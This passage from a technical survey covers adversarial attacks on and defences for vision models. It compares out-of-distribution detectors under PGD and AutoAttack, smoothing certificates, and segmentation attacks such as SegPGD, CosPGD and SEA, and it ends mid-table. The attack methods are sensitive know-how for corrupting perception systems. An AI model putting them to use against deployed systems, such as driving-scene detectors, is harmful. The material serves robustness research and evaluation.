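Ordinary adversarial training uses only images that belong to one of the network's classes, so most defences for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors add outliers to the training data. Outliers are images from another dataset that stand in for the unfamiliar inputs a detector may later receive.

### Adversarial training with outliers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, proposed ALOE, which attacks both familiar images and outliers during training. If $F_\theta(x)_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ out of $K$, ALOE solves

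$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_k\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, so it trains the network to spread probability evenly across classes on outliers. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a loss of 2.30, while a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives 4.15. In each training step, PGD first searches for changes that lower the network's confidence on familiar images and raise it on outliers, and the update then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on both. After training, any score based on class probabilities can serve as the detector.

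Chen and colleagues took the outliers for ALOE from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An earlier method, outlier exposure, used such images without attacking them, and a ten-step attack with a budget of only 1/255 raised its false positive rate by 95.52 percentage points. ALOE improved AUROC under attack by up to 58.4 points over the previous best method. It also beat two simpler versions, one without outliers and one with unaltered outliers. But later tests used a larger budget of 8/255.

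ATOM gives the classifier an extra class for outliers and uses the probability of that class as the OOD score. It trains on informative outliers rather than randomly drawn ones, and it attacks some of them. It doesn't attack familiar images during training, so the detector remains vulnerable to false alarms.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that a fixed set of outliers covers only a small part of what a detector might see. Their own defence, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), therefore also generates artificial outliers. It has three parts:

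- The feature extractor $f$ is a robust classifier without its last layer. Its training method, HAT, moves each image twice as far as the attack did and gives the result the label that an ordinary network assigns to the attacked image. This discourages the classifier from holding on to a label far beyond the budget, which would cost accuracy.
- The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into artificial feature vectors.
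- The discriminator $D$ takes a feature vector and estimates the probability that it came from a familiar image.

The discriminator tries to maximise the following quantity and the generator tries to minimise it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\log\min_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\log\Big(1-\max_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))\Big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big).$$

The real outliers were photographs of food, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. PGD attacks the familiar images and the real outliers but not the generated vectors. The generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, and also attacking its output did not make the detector more robust in a two-dimensional example.

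The robust feature extractor was essential. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, AUROC was 0.693 with it and 0.029 with an ordinary extractor. Without any extractor, the generator had to produce whole images, and AUROC was at most 0.560.

### Re-tests with stronger attacks

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested these defences with end-to-end attacks that used perturbations of up to 8/255. They used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and averaged each figure over eight out-of-distribution datasets. They ran PGD for 100 steps against ATD and ATOM but only ten against the other defences, so the comparison, if anything, favours the others.

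| Defence | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, softmax | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| HAT, softmax | 0.770 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.325 |
| ALOE, softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

ATOM's performance collapses when the attack starts from in-distribution images, as its training would suggest. ALOE does much better, but when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are attacked, it performs slightly worse than HAT, which was trained without outliers.

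OSAD uses no outliers. It adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained classifier, which must also reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one and recognise transformations of the image. OSAD was originally tested only with attacks on the classifier, which made it look stronger than it was. When only familiar images are attacked, its AUROC is 0.813 under an attack on the classifier but 0.544 under an attack on the detection score. When unfamiliar images are attacked too, its AUROC falls to 0.251. An attack on the detector also does less damage to classification, leaving OSAD's accuracy at 0.777, whereas an attack on the classifier cuts it to 0.419.

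ATD's 0.693 comes from its own inventors. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, retrained the main defences with one network, ResNet-18, and one training procedure, and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. Their own method, HALO, extends TRADES, a version of adversarial training with separate terms for accuracy and stability. For a familiar image, TRADES minimises

$$-\log F_\theta(x)_y+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(F_\theta(x),F_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

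where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities change under attack. HALO adds HAT's extra examples. It also trains on outliers, for which it replaces the first term with the distance from equal probabilities and keeps the second. In the table, CIFAR-10 is again the familiar set, and the averages are over six unfamiliar sets.

| Defence | No attack, average | Both attacked, CIFAR-100 | Both attacked, MNIST | Both attacked, average |
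|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| TRADES | 0.720 | 0.445 | 0.336 | 0.461 |
| ALOE | 0.765 | 0.319 | 0.414 | 0.359 |
| OSAD | 0.791 | 0.332 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.350 | 0.955 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.489 | 0.771 | 0.618 |

Much of ATD's average comes from MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10. On the other five sets, ATD scored between 0.350 and 0.460. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's unstable training against a generator caused it to overfit to such simple images. The eight sets used for the original 0.693 also included MNIST, so that figure probably overstates how well ATD recognises unfamiliar photographs.

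The TRADES results are some evidence against the idea behind most of these methods, that a detector needs training attacks on both familiar images and outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue for this idea with a two-dimensional example in which training attacks on one group gave no real protection for the other. But in their experiments TRADES, which was trained without outliers, came second to HALO on every dataset except MNIST when both groups were attacked. Outliers did still help, since TRADES had the lowest AUROC without an attack and HALO's advantage over it was large everywhere.

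HALO still scored slightly worse than guessing on CIFAR-100 when both sides were attacked. When only one side was attacked, it scored 0.669 or 0.675, depending on which. Those two scores are higher than any earlier method's on that pair of datasets, but far below what a safety monitor would need.

### Stabilised representations

AROS tries to make a perturbation die out inside the network. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) first adversarially train a classifier on familiar images only, then remove its last layer and keep the feature vector $r$. They fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's vectors, sample new vectors from it, and keep those that are less likely than 99.9% of that class's real vectors. The method uses these samples as artificial outliers, so it needs no second image collection.

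Both kinds of vector then go through a neural ordinary differential equation. This layer treats the vector as the starting position of a moving point, $z(0)=r$, and lets the point move for a fixed time according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z),$$

where $h$ is a small trained network. A final layer reads the end position and gives the probability that the input is unfamiliar.

A point $z^*$ is an equilibrium if $h(z^*)=0$, so a state that starts there stays there. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of $h$ at $z^*$. A small displacement $u$ from the equilibrium changes approximately as $du/dt=Au$, and shrinks to zero if all eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real parts. In one dimension with $A=-2$, the displacement after time $t$ is $e^{-2t}$ times its original size. AROS runs for five units of time, so in this example about 0.00005 of the original displacement would remain.

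The training loss doesn't use the eigenvalues directly. It relies on a simpler condition that is sufficient: every diagonal entry of $A$ is negative and larger in size than all other entries in its row combined. With derivatives taken at the training vectors, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}+\gamma_1\|h(r)\|_2+\gamma_2\exp\Big(\sum_i A_{ii}\Big)+\gamma_3\exp\Big(\sum_i\Big(-|A_{ii}|+\sum_{j\ne i}|A_{ij}|\Big)\Big).$$

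CE is the cross-entropy for telling familiar vectors from artificial outliers. The second term pushes each training vector to be an equilibrium, the third favours negative diagonal entries, and the fourth favours large ones. (Mirzaei and Mathis print a minus sign before the sum in the third term, which would reward positive entries, but they explain that the entries should be negative.) The final layer's weight vectors are perpendicular, which is meant to keep the equilibria of the two groups far apart.

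The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with images from both datasets attacked at 8/255. Adaptive AutoAttack is a variant of AutoAttack that adapts its starting directions to the model.

| Attack | ALOE | ATD | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.882 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 0.161 | 0.371 | 0.801 |
| AutoAttack | 0.148 | 0.362 | 0.789 |
| Adaptive AutoAttack | 0.115 | 0.348 | 0.764 |

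ATD's 0.371 is close to the 0.350 that Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured on the same pair, which makes both re-tests more credible. ALOE's figures differ more (0.161 against 0.319), so the choice of network and training details matters.

If AROS's figures hold, it far outperforms every other defence here. At twice the budget, 16/255, it still scored 0.703. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, it scored 0.743 without an attack and 0.670 under PGD. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, its scores under PGD ranged from 0.681 to 0.753 over five unfamiliar sets. Almost all of this robustness depends on the stability terms. When Mirzaei and Mathis trained the same system with cross-entropy alone, AUROC under PGD fell from 0.801 to 0.176. Replacing the artificial outliers with random noise lowered it only to 0.765.

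The stability theorems do not provide a certificate, because they apply only close to an equilibrium and give no bound on how close. An 8/255 change to the image might move the feature vector out of the region where displacements shrink, and the vector would then converge to the wrong equilibrium. Training also doesn't strictly enforce the condition, because the loss sums over the rows of the matrix, so other rows can offset one that violates it.

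If the condition held everywhere by a fixed margin, the system would converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs would end up in the same place. A system that keeps them apart therefore needs a boundary where the condition fails, and attackers look for that boundary.

An earlier defence of this kind gives reason to doubt the robustness measurements. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a classifier from differential equations that they proved to be stable. Without adversarial training, a network with one block of these equations as its first layer kept 62.35% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255, while a comparable network trained with TRADES kept 45.24%. They traced the result to the numerical solver, because solvers that adapt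 the step size can hide the gradients that PGD needs. These solvers did not stop the CW attack, which uses a loss with more reliable gradients, or SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone.

AROS uses a fifth-order Runge–Kutta solver, from the same family as DOPRI5, one of the adaptive solvers that gave PGD misleading gradients in Huang and colleagues' tests. AROS also kept an AUROC of 0.567 under PGD with an ordinary, non-robust feature extractor, and robustness without adversarial training has often been a sign of hidden gradients. But there is also some evidence against hidden gradients in AROS. AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered the score only from 0.801 to 0.789. Transfer attacks at 16/255 left AROS between 0.823 and 0.847, while PGD on its own gradients lowered it to 0.703, so those gradients carry useful information.

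Hidden gradients therefore probably explain at most part of the result. All of AROS's figures come from its inventors. An attack that computes gradients through a fixed-step solver in place of the original, or a long SPSA attack on the OOD score, would test AROS much better than more steps of PGD.

### Smoothing without retraining

Every defence described so far requires training a network, which for AROS on ImageNet took about 430 hours on one graphics card. ROSS, by Stoica and colleagues, works with an already trained classifier and any existing OOD score. It makes 25 copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each, and computes the score of every copy. It then keeps the median $m$ of the 25 scores and their spread $s$, which is the median distance of the scores from $m$.

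The idea is that the scores of unfamiliar images change more under noise. Stability alone is a poor guide, though, because an image very unlike the training data can get a steady low score. ROSS therefore rewards stability only when the median is above a cutoff $c$, which 95% of familiar images exceed:

$$s_{\mathrm{ROSS}}=\min(c,m)+\max(0,m-c)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{s}\Big),\qquad\lambda=0.05.$$

Suppose the cutoff is 0.60. An image with median 0.90 and spread 0.01 scores 0.60 + 0.30 × 6 = 2.40. An image with the same median but a spread of 0.10 scores 0.60 + 0.30 × 1.5 = 1.05. An image with median 0.50 scores 0.50 whatever its spread.

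The best version on CIFAR-10 used the fDBD score. The table gives its AUROC with one side attacked at a time.

| Budget | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| 2/255 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 4/255 | 0.743 | 0.746 |
| 8/255 | 0.591 | 0.588 |

Without ROSS, the same score fell to 0.355 and 0.179 at 8/255. PRO, a rival method that searches for the perturbation that lowers the score most, raised these to 0.541 and 0.196. ROSS's two results are similar because it doesn't favour a direction. But 0.59 is still close to guessing. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ROSS missed 82% of the attacked unfamiliar ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it scored 0.426 and 0.447.

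The noise level sets the balance between ordinary performance and robustness. These figures use the GEN score and an 8/255 attack on unfamiliar images.

| Noise | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

ROSS's 0.59 isn't directly comparable with ATD's 0.693, which is for attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images at once. HALO is a fairer comparison, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the same type of network, the same six unfamiliar sets, and the same attack budget and number of PGD steps. HALO averages 0.778 when familiar images are attacked and 0.796 when unfamiliar ones are, and it also does better than ROSS without an attack, at 0.911. Retraining is therefore well worth the effort where possible, but ROSS has the advantage of adding only about 2 milliseconds per image and leaving the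 classifier unchanged.

The attacks in the main tests of ROSS followed the gradient of the underlying score on the image itself, without the noisy copies, the median or the reward for stability. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that targets the full ROSS score by averaging gradients over random noise. With five copies and a budget of 4/255, it left AUROC about three percentage points higher than the simpler attack did. They take this as a sign that the simpler attack is already close to the best one.

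An attacker who knows about ROSS can always submit the images that the simpler attack produced, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong as the simpler one. This adaptive attack was weaker, so it probably searched poorly, perhaps because five noisy copies gave it a very rough gradient. The appendix gives no such result at 8/255 or with 25 copies. The figure of 0.59 is best read as an upper limit.

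### What smoothing can guarantee

Part of ROSS does come with a mathematical guarantee, although Stoica and colleagues report only measured results. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, proved how far an attack can shift the median of a score under Gaussian noise. Let $q_p(x)$ be the $p$-th quantile of the score when noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to $x$, so that $q_{0.5}$ is the median. If the attacker's change has Euclidean length at most $\rho$, then

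$$q_{\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;q_{0.5}(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(\rho/\sigma)}(x),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

The attack only moves the centre of the noise cloud, and the old and new clouds overlap. Suppose half of the original cloud scores below some value. Moving the cloud by $\rho$ changes this share the most when the inputs scoring below that value are everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The share then becomes $\Phi(\rho/\sigma)$ or $\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)$, so it stays between these two values for any network, however irregular.

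If the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the attack changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.25, the ratio of change to noise is 1. Since $\Phi(-1)=0.159$ and $\Phi(1)=0.841$, the median score after the attack must lie between the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles of the original scores. If the 84.1st percentile for an unfamiliar image is below the detector's threshold, no change of that size can make a detector that uses the median accept the image.

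In practice the percentiles have to be estimated from samples. The lowest of 25 noisy scores lies below the 15.9th percentile with 98.7% probability, so ROSS's 25 copies would be enough for a bound of this kind. But ROSS uses noise of 0.1, so the change it could certify has Euclidean length 0.1. If that change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, each value changes by less than half a step out of 255. The bound also covers only the median, because the spread is not a quantile of a fixed score.

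Changing every value of a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}=1.74$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, that is about seven standard deviations, and the lower bound becomes a percentile that only about two noisy copies in a trillion would fall below. Getting back to the 15.9th percentile would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.74, which is larger than the whole range from black to white, and ROSS's AUROC already drops to 0.588 at 0.25. The mismatch is worse for larger images, because the Euclidean length of an 8/255 change grows with the square root of the number of values, reaching 20.9 for a colour image of 384 by 384 pixels.

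One way to tolerate more noise is to remove it again before the classifier sees the image. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a diffusion model for this, a generator trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The denoiser and the classifier together still form one function of the noisy image, so the theory of smoothing applies without retraining the classifier. For a confidence that lies between 0 and 1 and has average $\bar c$ over the noise, the average after an attack is at most

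$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar c)+\rho/\sigma\big).$$

An unfamiliar image with an average confidence of 0.30 could thus reach at most 0.68 when $\rho=\sigma$.

The guarantee limits how far the score can move, but it doesn't ensure that the score was right to begin with. A diffusion model trained on familiar images may alter an unfamiliar image until it looks familiar. Mirzaei and Mathis explain the weak results of AdvRAD, a detector that cleans its inputs with a diffusion model, this way. AdvRAD scored 0.610 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 without an attack and 0.490 under PGD. A denoiser trained on broader data might avoid the problem.

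### Confidence far from the data and around outliers

Other guarantees concern the confidence of the network directly. They grew out of a negative result by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. A ReLU network, the most common type, is built from linear functions and a step that sets negative values to zero. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. If someone multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger number $t$, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the raw output for each class is a straight line in $t$:

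$$z_k(tx)=t\,v_k\cdot x+a_k .$$

If one class's line has the largest slope, its lead over all others grows without limit and its probability tends to 1. For two classes whose slopes differ by 0.5 and whose constants are equal, the confidence is 62% at $t=1$, 99.3% at $t=10$ and 99.995% at $t=20$. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every direction, unless two classes have the same slopes.

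No amount of training on outliers can remove this behaviour from a plain ReLU classifier with softmax confidence. The theorem explains why low confidence on unfamiliar inputs is not automatic, but its practical reach is limited. Image values must lie between 0 and 1, so most of the inputs it covers are not images. It also doesn't cover detectors that use a distance instead of confidence, or small perturbations, so it doesn't explain why a change of 1/255 defeats a detector.

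Hein and colleagues also proposed ACET, which searches near each outlier for the point where the network is most confident and lowers the confidence there. Like any attack, this search can miss the worst point. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD, which replaces the search with a bound on the network's confidence that holds for every point near the outlier.

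The method is interval arithmetic. Each pixel value can lie anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of its original, and the computer passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. Suppose that a unit computes $2x_1-3x_2$ and both inputs lie between 0.49 and 0.51. The original output is −0.5, and the furthest it can move is 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.05, so the output lies between −0.55 and −0.45. The last layer gives an upper bound $\bar d_{kl}$ on how far class $k$ can lead class $l$, and then

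$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}p_k(x+\delta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sum_l \exp(\bar d_{kl})^{-1}} .$$

Training lowers this bound on outliers. At test time, the same calculation gives a certificate for each new unfamiliar image, even one from a collection not used in training, though the bound for such an image may not be useful.

Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, without accounting for how the units depend on one another. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives $a-a$ a range of −1 to 1, although it is always 0. Such errors build up over the layers, so the bounds are useless for an ordinary deep network. A network trained to keep them tight loses accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the certificates covered changes of up to 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

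ProoD avoids most of the loss in accuracy. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) leave the classifier alone and add a small second network, which estimates the probability $g(x)$ that the image is familiar. They combine the two as

$$p(y\mid x)=g(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1-g(x)}{K}.$$

If $g$ is close to 0, all classes get nearly the same probability. The class with the highest probability is always the one that the original classifier would have chosen, so accuracy doesn't change. Only the small network needs interval bounds. If those bounds prove that $g$ stays below 0.1 for every allowed change to an image, the confidence with ten classes can't exceed 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19, however badly the attacker fools the large classifier. Meinke and colleagues also restricted the signs of the small network's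 last-layer weights so that $g$ tends to zero far from the data, which removes the problem in the 2019 theorem.

Both certificates limit how confident the system can become about an unfamiliar image. They do not limit how far an attacker can lower its confidence in a familiar one, so they do not guard against false alarms. Their perturbation budget is also less than a third of the 8/255 at which the empirical defences were tested.

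### Robust detection and robust classification

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that, ignoring computing time, detecting an attacked image is not much easier than classifying it correctly. Suppose a system assigns the right class to clean images, and for any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of a clean image, it either assigns that image's class or rejects the input. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects and withstands every change up to $\varepsilon/2$.

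One can classify an input $x'$ by searching all points within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the system accepts, and returning that point's class. If an attacker made $x'$ by moving a clean image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the search must succeed, because the system accepts $x$ and $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$. Any other accepted point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$, so it also has the right class.

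The new classifier is impractical because its search could take an astronomically long time, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector catches nearly all attacks at 8/255, it implies a classifier that is nearly perfect at 4/255. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he examined implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built, which suggests that the detectors' tests were too weak.

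The theorem applies directly to a system meant to reject familiar images that have been attacked. *Out-of-Distribution Data* groups this aim under unified robustness. The theorem doesn't apply to a detector that should accept an attacked photograph of a cat because it still shows a cat. Such a detector could work perfectly without helping to tell attacked photographs of cats from attacked photographs of dogs.

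Robust out-of-distribution detectors are hard to build. A detector that correctly labels every altered image as familiar or unfamiliar is a robust two-class classifier, and its training data contain only a sample of the unfamiliar class. If the unfamiliar images closely resemble the familiar ones, robust detection is nearly the same problem as robust classification. For example, someone with a perfectly robust detector for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each treating the other nine as unfamiliar, could classify any attacked image by checking which detector accepts it. Robustly detecting handwritten digits among photographs would not solve the classification problem in this way, which fits the gap between ATD's 0.955 on MNIST and its 0.350 on CIFAR-100.

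## Benchmarks of segmentation, object detection, depth and motion models

An out-of-distribution detector gives each image one score, but many vision systems produce far more outputs. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, an object detector draws labelled boxes around objects, and depth and motion networks estimate a distance or a movement for every pixel. An attacker can still use gradients to compute a perturbation, but that single perturbation has to corrupt thousands of outputs.

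### One perturbation for many outputs

A segmentation network classifies each of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 image. The attacker controls three values per pixel, 786,432 in total, and each value affects the classification of many surrounding pixels. A change that makes the network label road as grass in one place may strengthen the correct label in another. So an attack can succeed in part of an image and fail in the rest, and the reported result depends on how researchers count success.

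Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels assigned the right class. The more common measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct map assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages over classes. Suppose 90 of 100 pixels show road and 10 show a pedestrian, and an attack makes the model label all 100 as road. Accuracy is still 90%, but the overlap is 90/100 for road and 0 for the pedestrian, so mIoU is only 45%.

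A detector can miss an object, invent one or give one the wrong label. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), combines all three errors. Suppose an image contains one car, and the detector finds it with a confidence of 0.8. Its average precision for cars is 1. If an attack adds nine phantom cars with higher confidence, the real car ranks tenth and the score falls to 0.1, although the detector still finds it. If the attack hides the car or makes the detector label it a bus, the score is 0. A phantom car might make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, while a missed one might cause a collision, so a fall in mAP alone doesn't show how dangerous an attack is. In one example from *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a PGD attack made a detector report objects that did not exist, whereas simulated blur and fog made it miss most of the real ones.

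### The first attack on both tasks

At each step, the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues added up gradients only for the pixels or candidate boxes that the network still classified correctly, which is also the main idea of later attacks. It stopped when none were left, or after 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection. On average, it needed 32 to 54 steps, depending on the network.

This attack had no fixed perturbation budget. Each step changed the most affected pixel value by 0.5 out of 255, and these changes accumulated. The root-mean-square change per pixel was at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 1/255, but individual values could change by much more. The large falls in mIoU and mAP that Xie and colleagues measured are therefore not comparable with later results at 8/255.

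Perturbations computed on one network worked best on other networks with the same backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. Those computed on a detector with the ZFNet backbone lowered the mAP of the same design, trained on more data, from 61.07% to 22.15%, but lowered the mAP of a detector with the VGG backbone only from 69.14% to 66.01%. In a separate test, perturbations from a VGG segmentation network lowered the VGG detector's mAP from 68.88% to 56.33%, while those from the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63%. Sharing a backbone thus mattered more than sharing a task, which is a concern because developers often build different systems on the same few public backbones.

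### Why wrong pixels waste the attack

The standard attack on a segmentation network is PGD with the cross-entropy loss summed over all pixels. If $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to a pixel's correct class, and $z_y$ is the raw output for that class, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1 .$$

When an attack maximizes cross-entropy loss, a pixel that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.9 contributes a gradient of size 0.1 at the correct class's logit. A pixel whose correct class has fallen to probability 0.01 contributes 0.99, although making it more wrong gains nothing. This does no harm in image classification, because there is only one decision to change. In segmentation, pixels that are already misclassified can outweigh those the attack still has to change.

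Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, gave the two groups different weights. With $N$ pixels and $T$ steps, the loss at step $t$ is

$$L_t=\frac{1-\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{\text{correct}}L_i+\frac{\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong}}L_i,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

In a 20-step attack, the first step gives misclassified pixels no weight. By the eleventh step, correctly classified pixels have a weight of 0.75 and misclassified ones 0.25, and at the end the weights are nearly equal. Gu and colleagues gradually increased the weight of misclassified pixels because pixels that the attack ignores can become correct again. They describe the 2017 attack as essentially the special case in which $\lambda$ is always 0, and found SegPGD more effective.

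SegPGD's weight jumps whenever a pixel changes from correct to wrong, which can make the gradient change direction from one step to the next. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the jump with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the pixel's class probabilities $p$ and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

$$w=\frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}.$$

With two classes, this weight is 0.99 when $p_y=0.9$ and 0.01 when $p_y=0.01$. On DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network, PGD with a budget of about 8/255 lowered mIoU to 6.79% on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. SegPGD lowered it to 2.69%, and CosPGD lowered it to almost 0 after 100 steps.

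### A stronger ensemble for segmentation

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) combined three attacks with different losses into an ensemble called SEA. One attack uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its gradient vanishes as $p_y$, the predicted probability of the correct class, approaches 0. Another uses masked cross-entropy, which leaves out every pixel that is already misclassified. The table compares one pixel's contribution to the gradient under each loss, assuming two classes and treating CosPGD's weight as a fixed multiplier.

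| Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | CosPGD | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

Only the proportions within a column matter, because PGD uses the sign of the total gradient. Every alternative to plain cross-entropy gives more weight to pixels that are still classified correctly or are only narrowly misclassified.

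The third attack in SEA aims at mIoU. An attacker who works on one image at a time cannot minimise mIoU directly, because its value depends on all test images together. Croce and colleagues therefore used an upper bound. If $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positive, false positive and false negative pixels for a class, then

$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}\;\le\;\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of the class's pixels that the network labels correctly. Its average over classes is a weighted count of correct pixels, which the attacker can lower one image at a time. Each pixel's weight is inversely proportional to the number of pixels in its class, so in the earlier example a pedestrian pixel counts nine times as much as a road pixel.

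Croce and colleagues also noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended budget, although larger budgets eventually drove accuracy to zero. So they run each attack for 90 steps at twice the intended budget, 90 steps at 1.5 times, and 120 steps at the intended budget. SEA runs all three attacks and keeps the worst result for each image, or searches for the combination of results that gives the lowest mIoU. The table shows pixel accuracy and mIoU in percent. ADE20K is a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes.

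| Network and budget | No attack | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, PASCAL VOC, 1/255 | 93.4 / 77.2 | 17.2 / 8.1 | 12.9 / 4.2 | 4.9 / 0.6 |
| Adversarial training with 2-step attacks, ADE20K, 1/255 | 73.4 / 36.4 | 18.3 / 4.4 | 9.9 / 2.2 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
| DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC, 8/255 | 92.8 / 76.0 | 4.5 / 3.2 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial training from a robust backbone, PASCAL VOC, 8/255 | 92.7 / 75.9 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 71.7 / 34.6 |

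In the first row, a change of 1/255 makes an ordinary segmentation network misclassify about 95% of pixels. The last row is evidence that SEA does not defeat every network, but even there CosPGD overstates mIoU by almost 13 percentage points.

SEA uses 900 steps in total and each of the other attacks uses 300, but the extra computation explains little of SEA's advantage, since the masked loss alone lowered accuracy to 1.1% in 300 steps on the ADE20K network in the second row. SEA apparently also used the shrinking budget with its new losses, while the older attacks ran without it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the losses.

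Croce and colleagues found that, of the two older attacks, SegPGD lowered accuracy more than CosPGD in all 18 combinations of network and budget they tried, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues found CosPGD stronger. The two groups used different networks and numbers of steps, so both may be right about their own settings, and it would be unwise to rely on either attack alone. Relying on SEA alone would also be unwise if a defence hides its gradients, because all of SEA's attacks follow gradients.

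### How a short attack misleads

Gu and colleagues adversarially trained two copies of PSPNet, another common segmentation network, on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from cities in and around Germany. They trained one copy against three-step PGD attacks and the other against seven-step attacks, then tested both at 8/255 with longer and longer PGD attacks.

| Steps in the test attack | mIoU, trained with 3 steps | mIoU, trained with 7 steps |
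|---|---|---|
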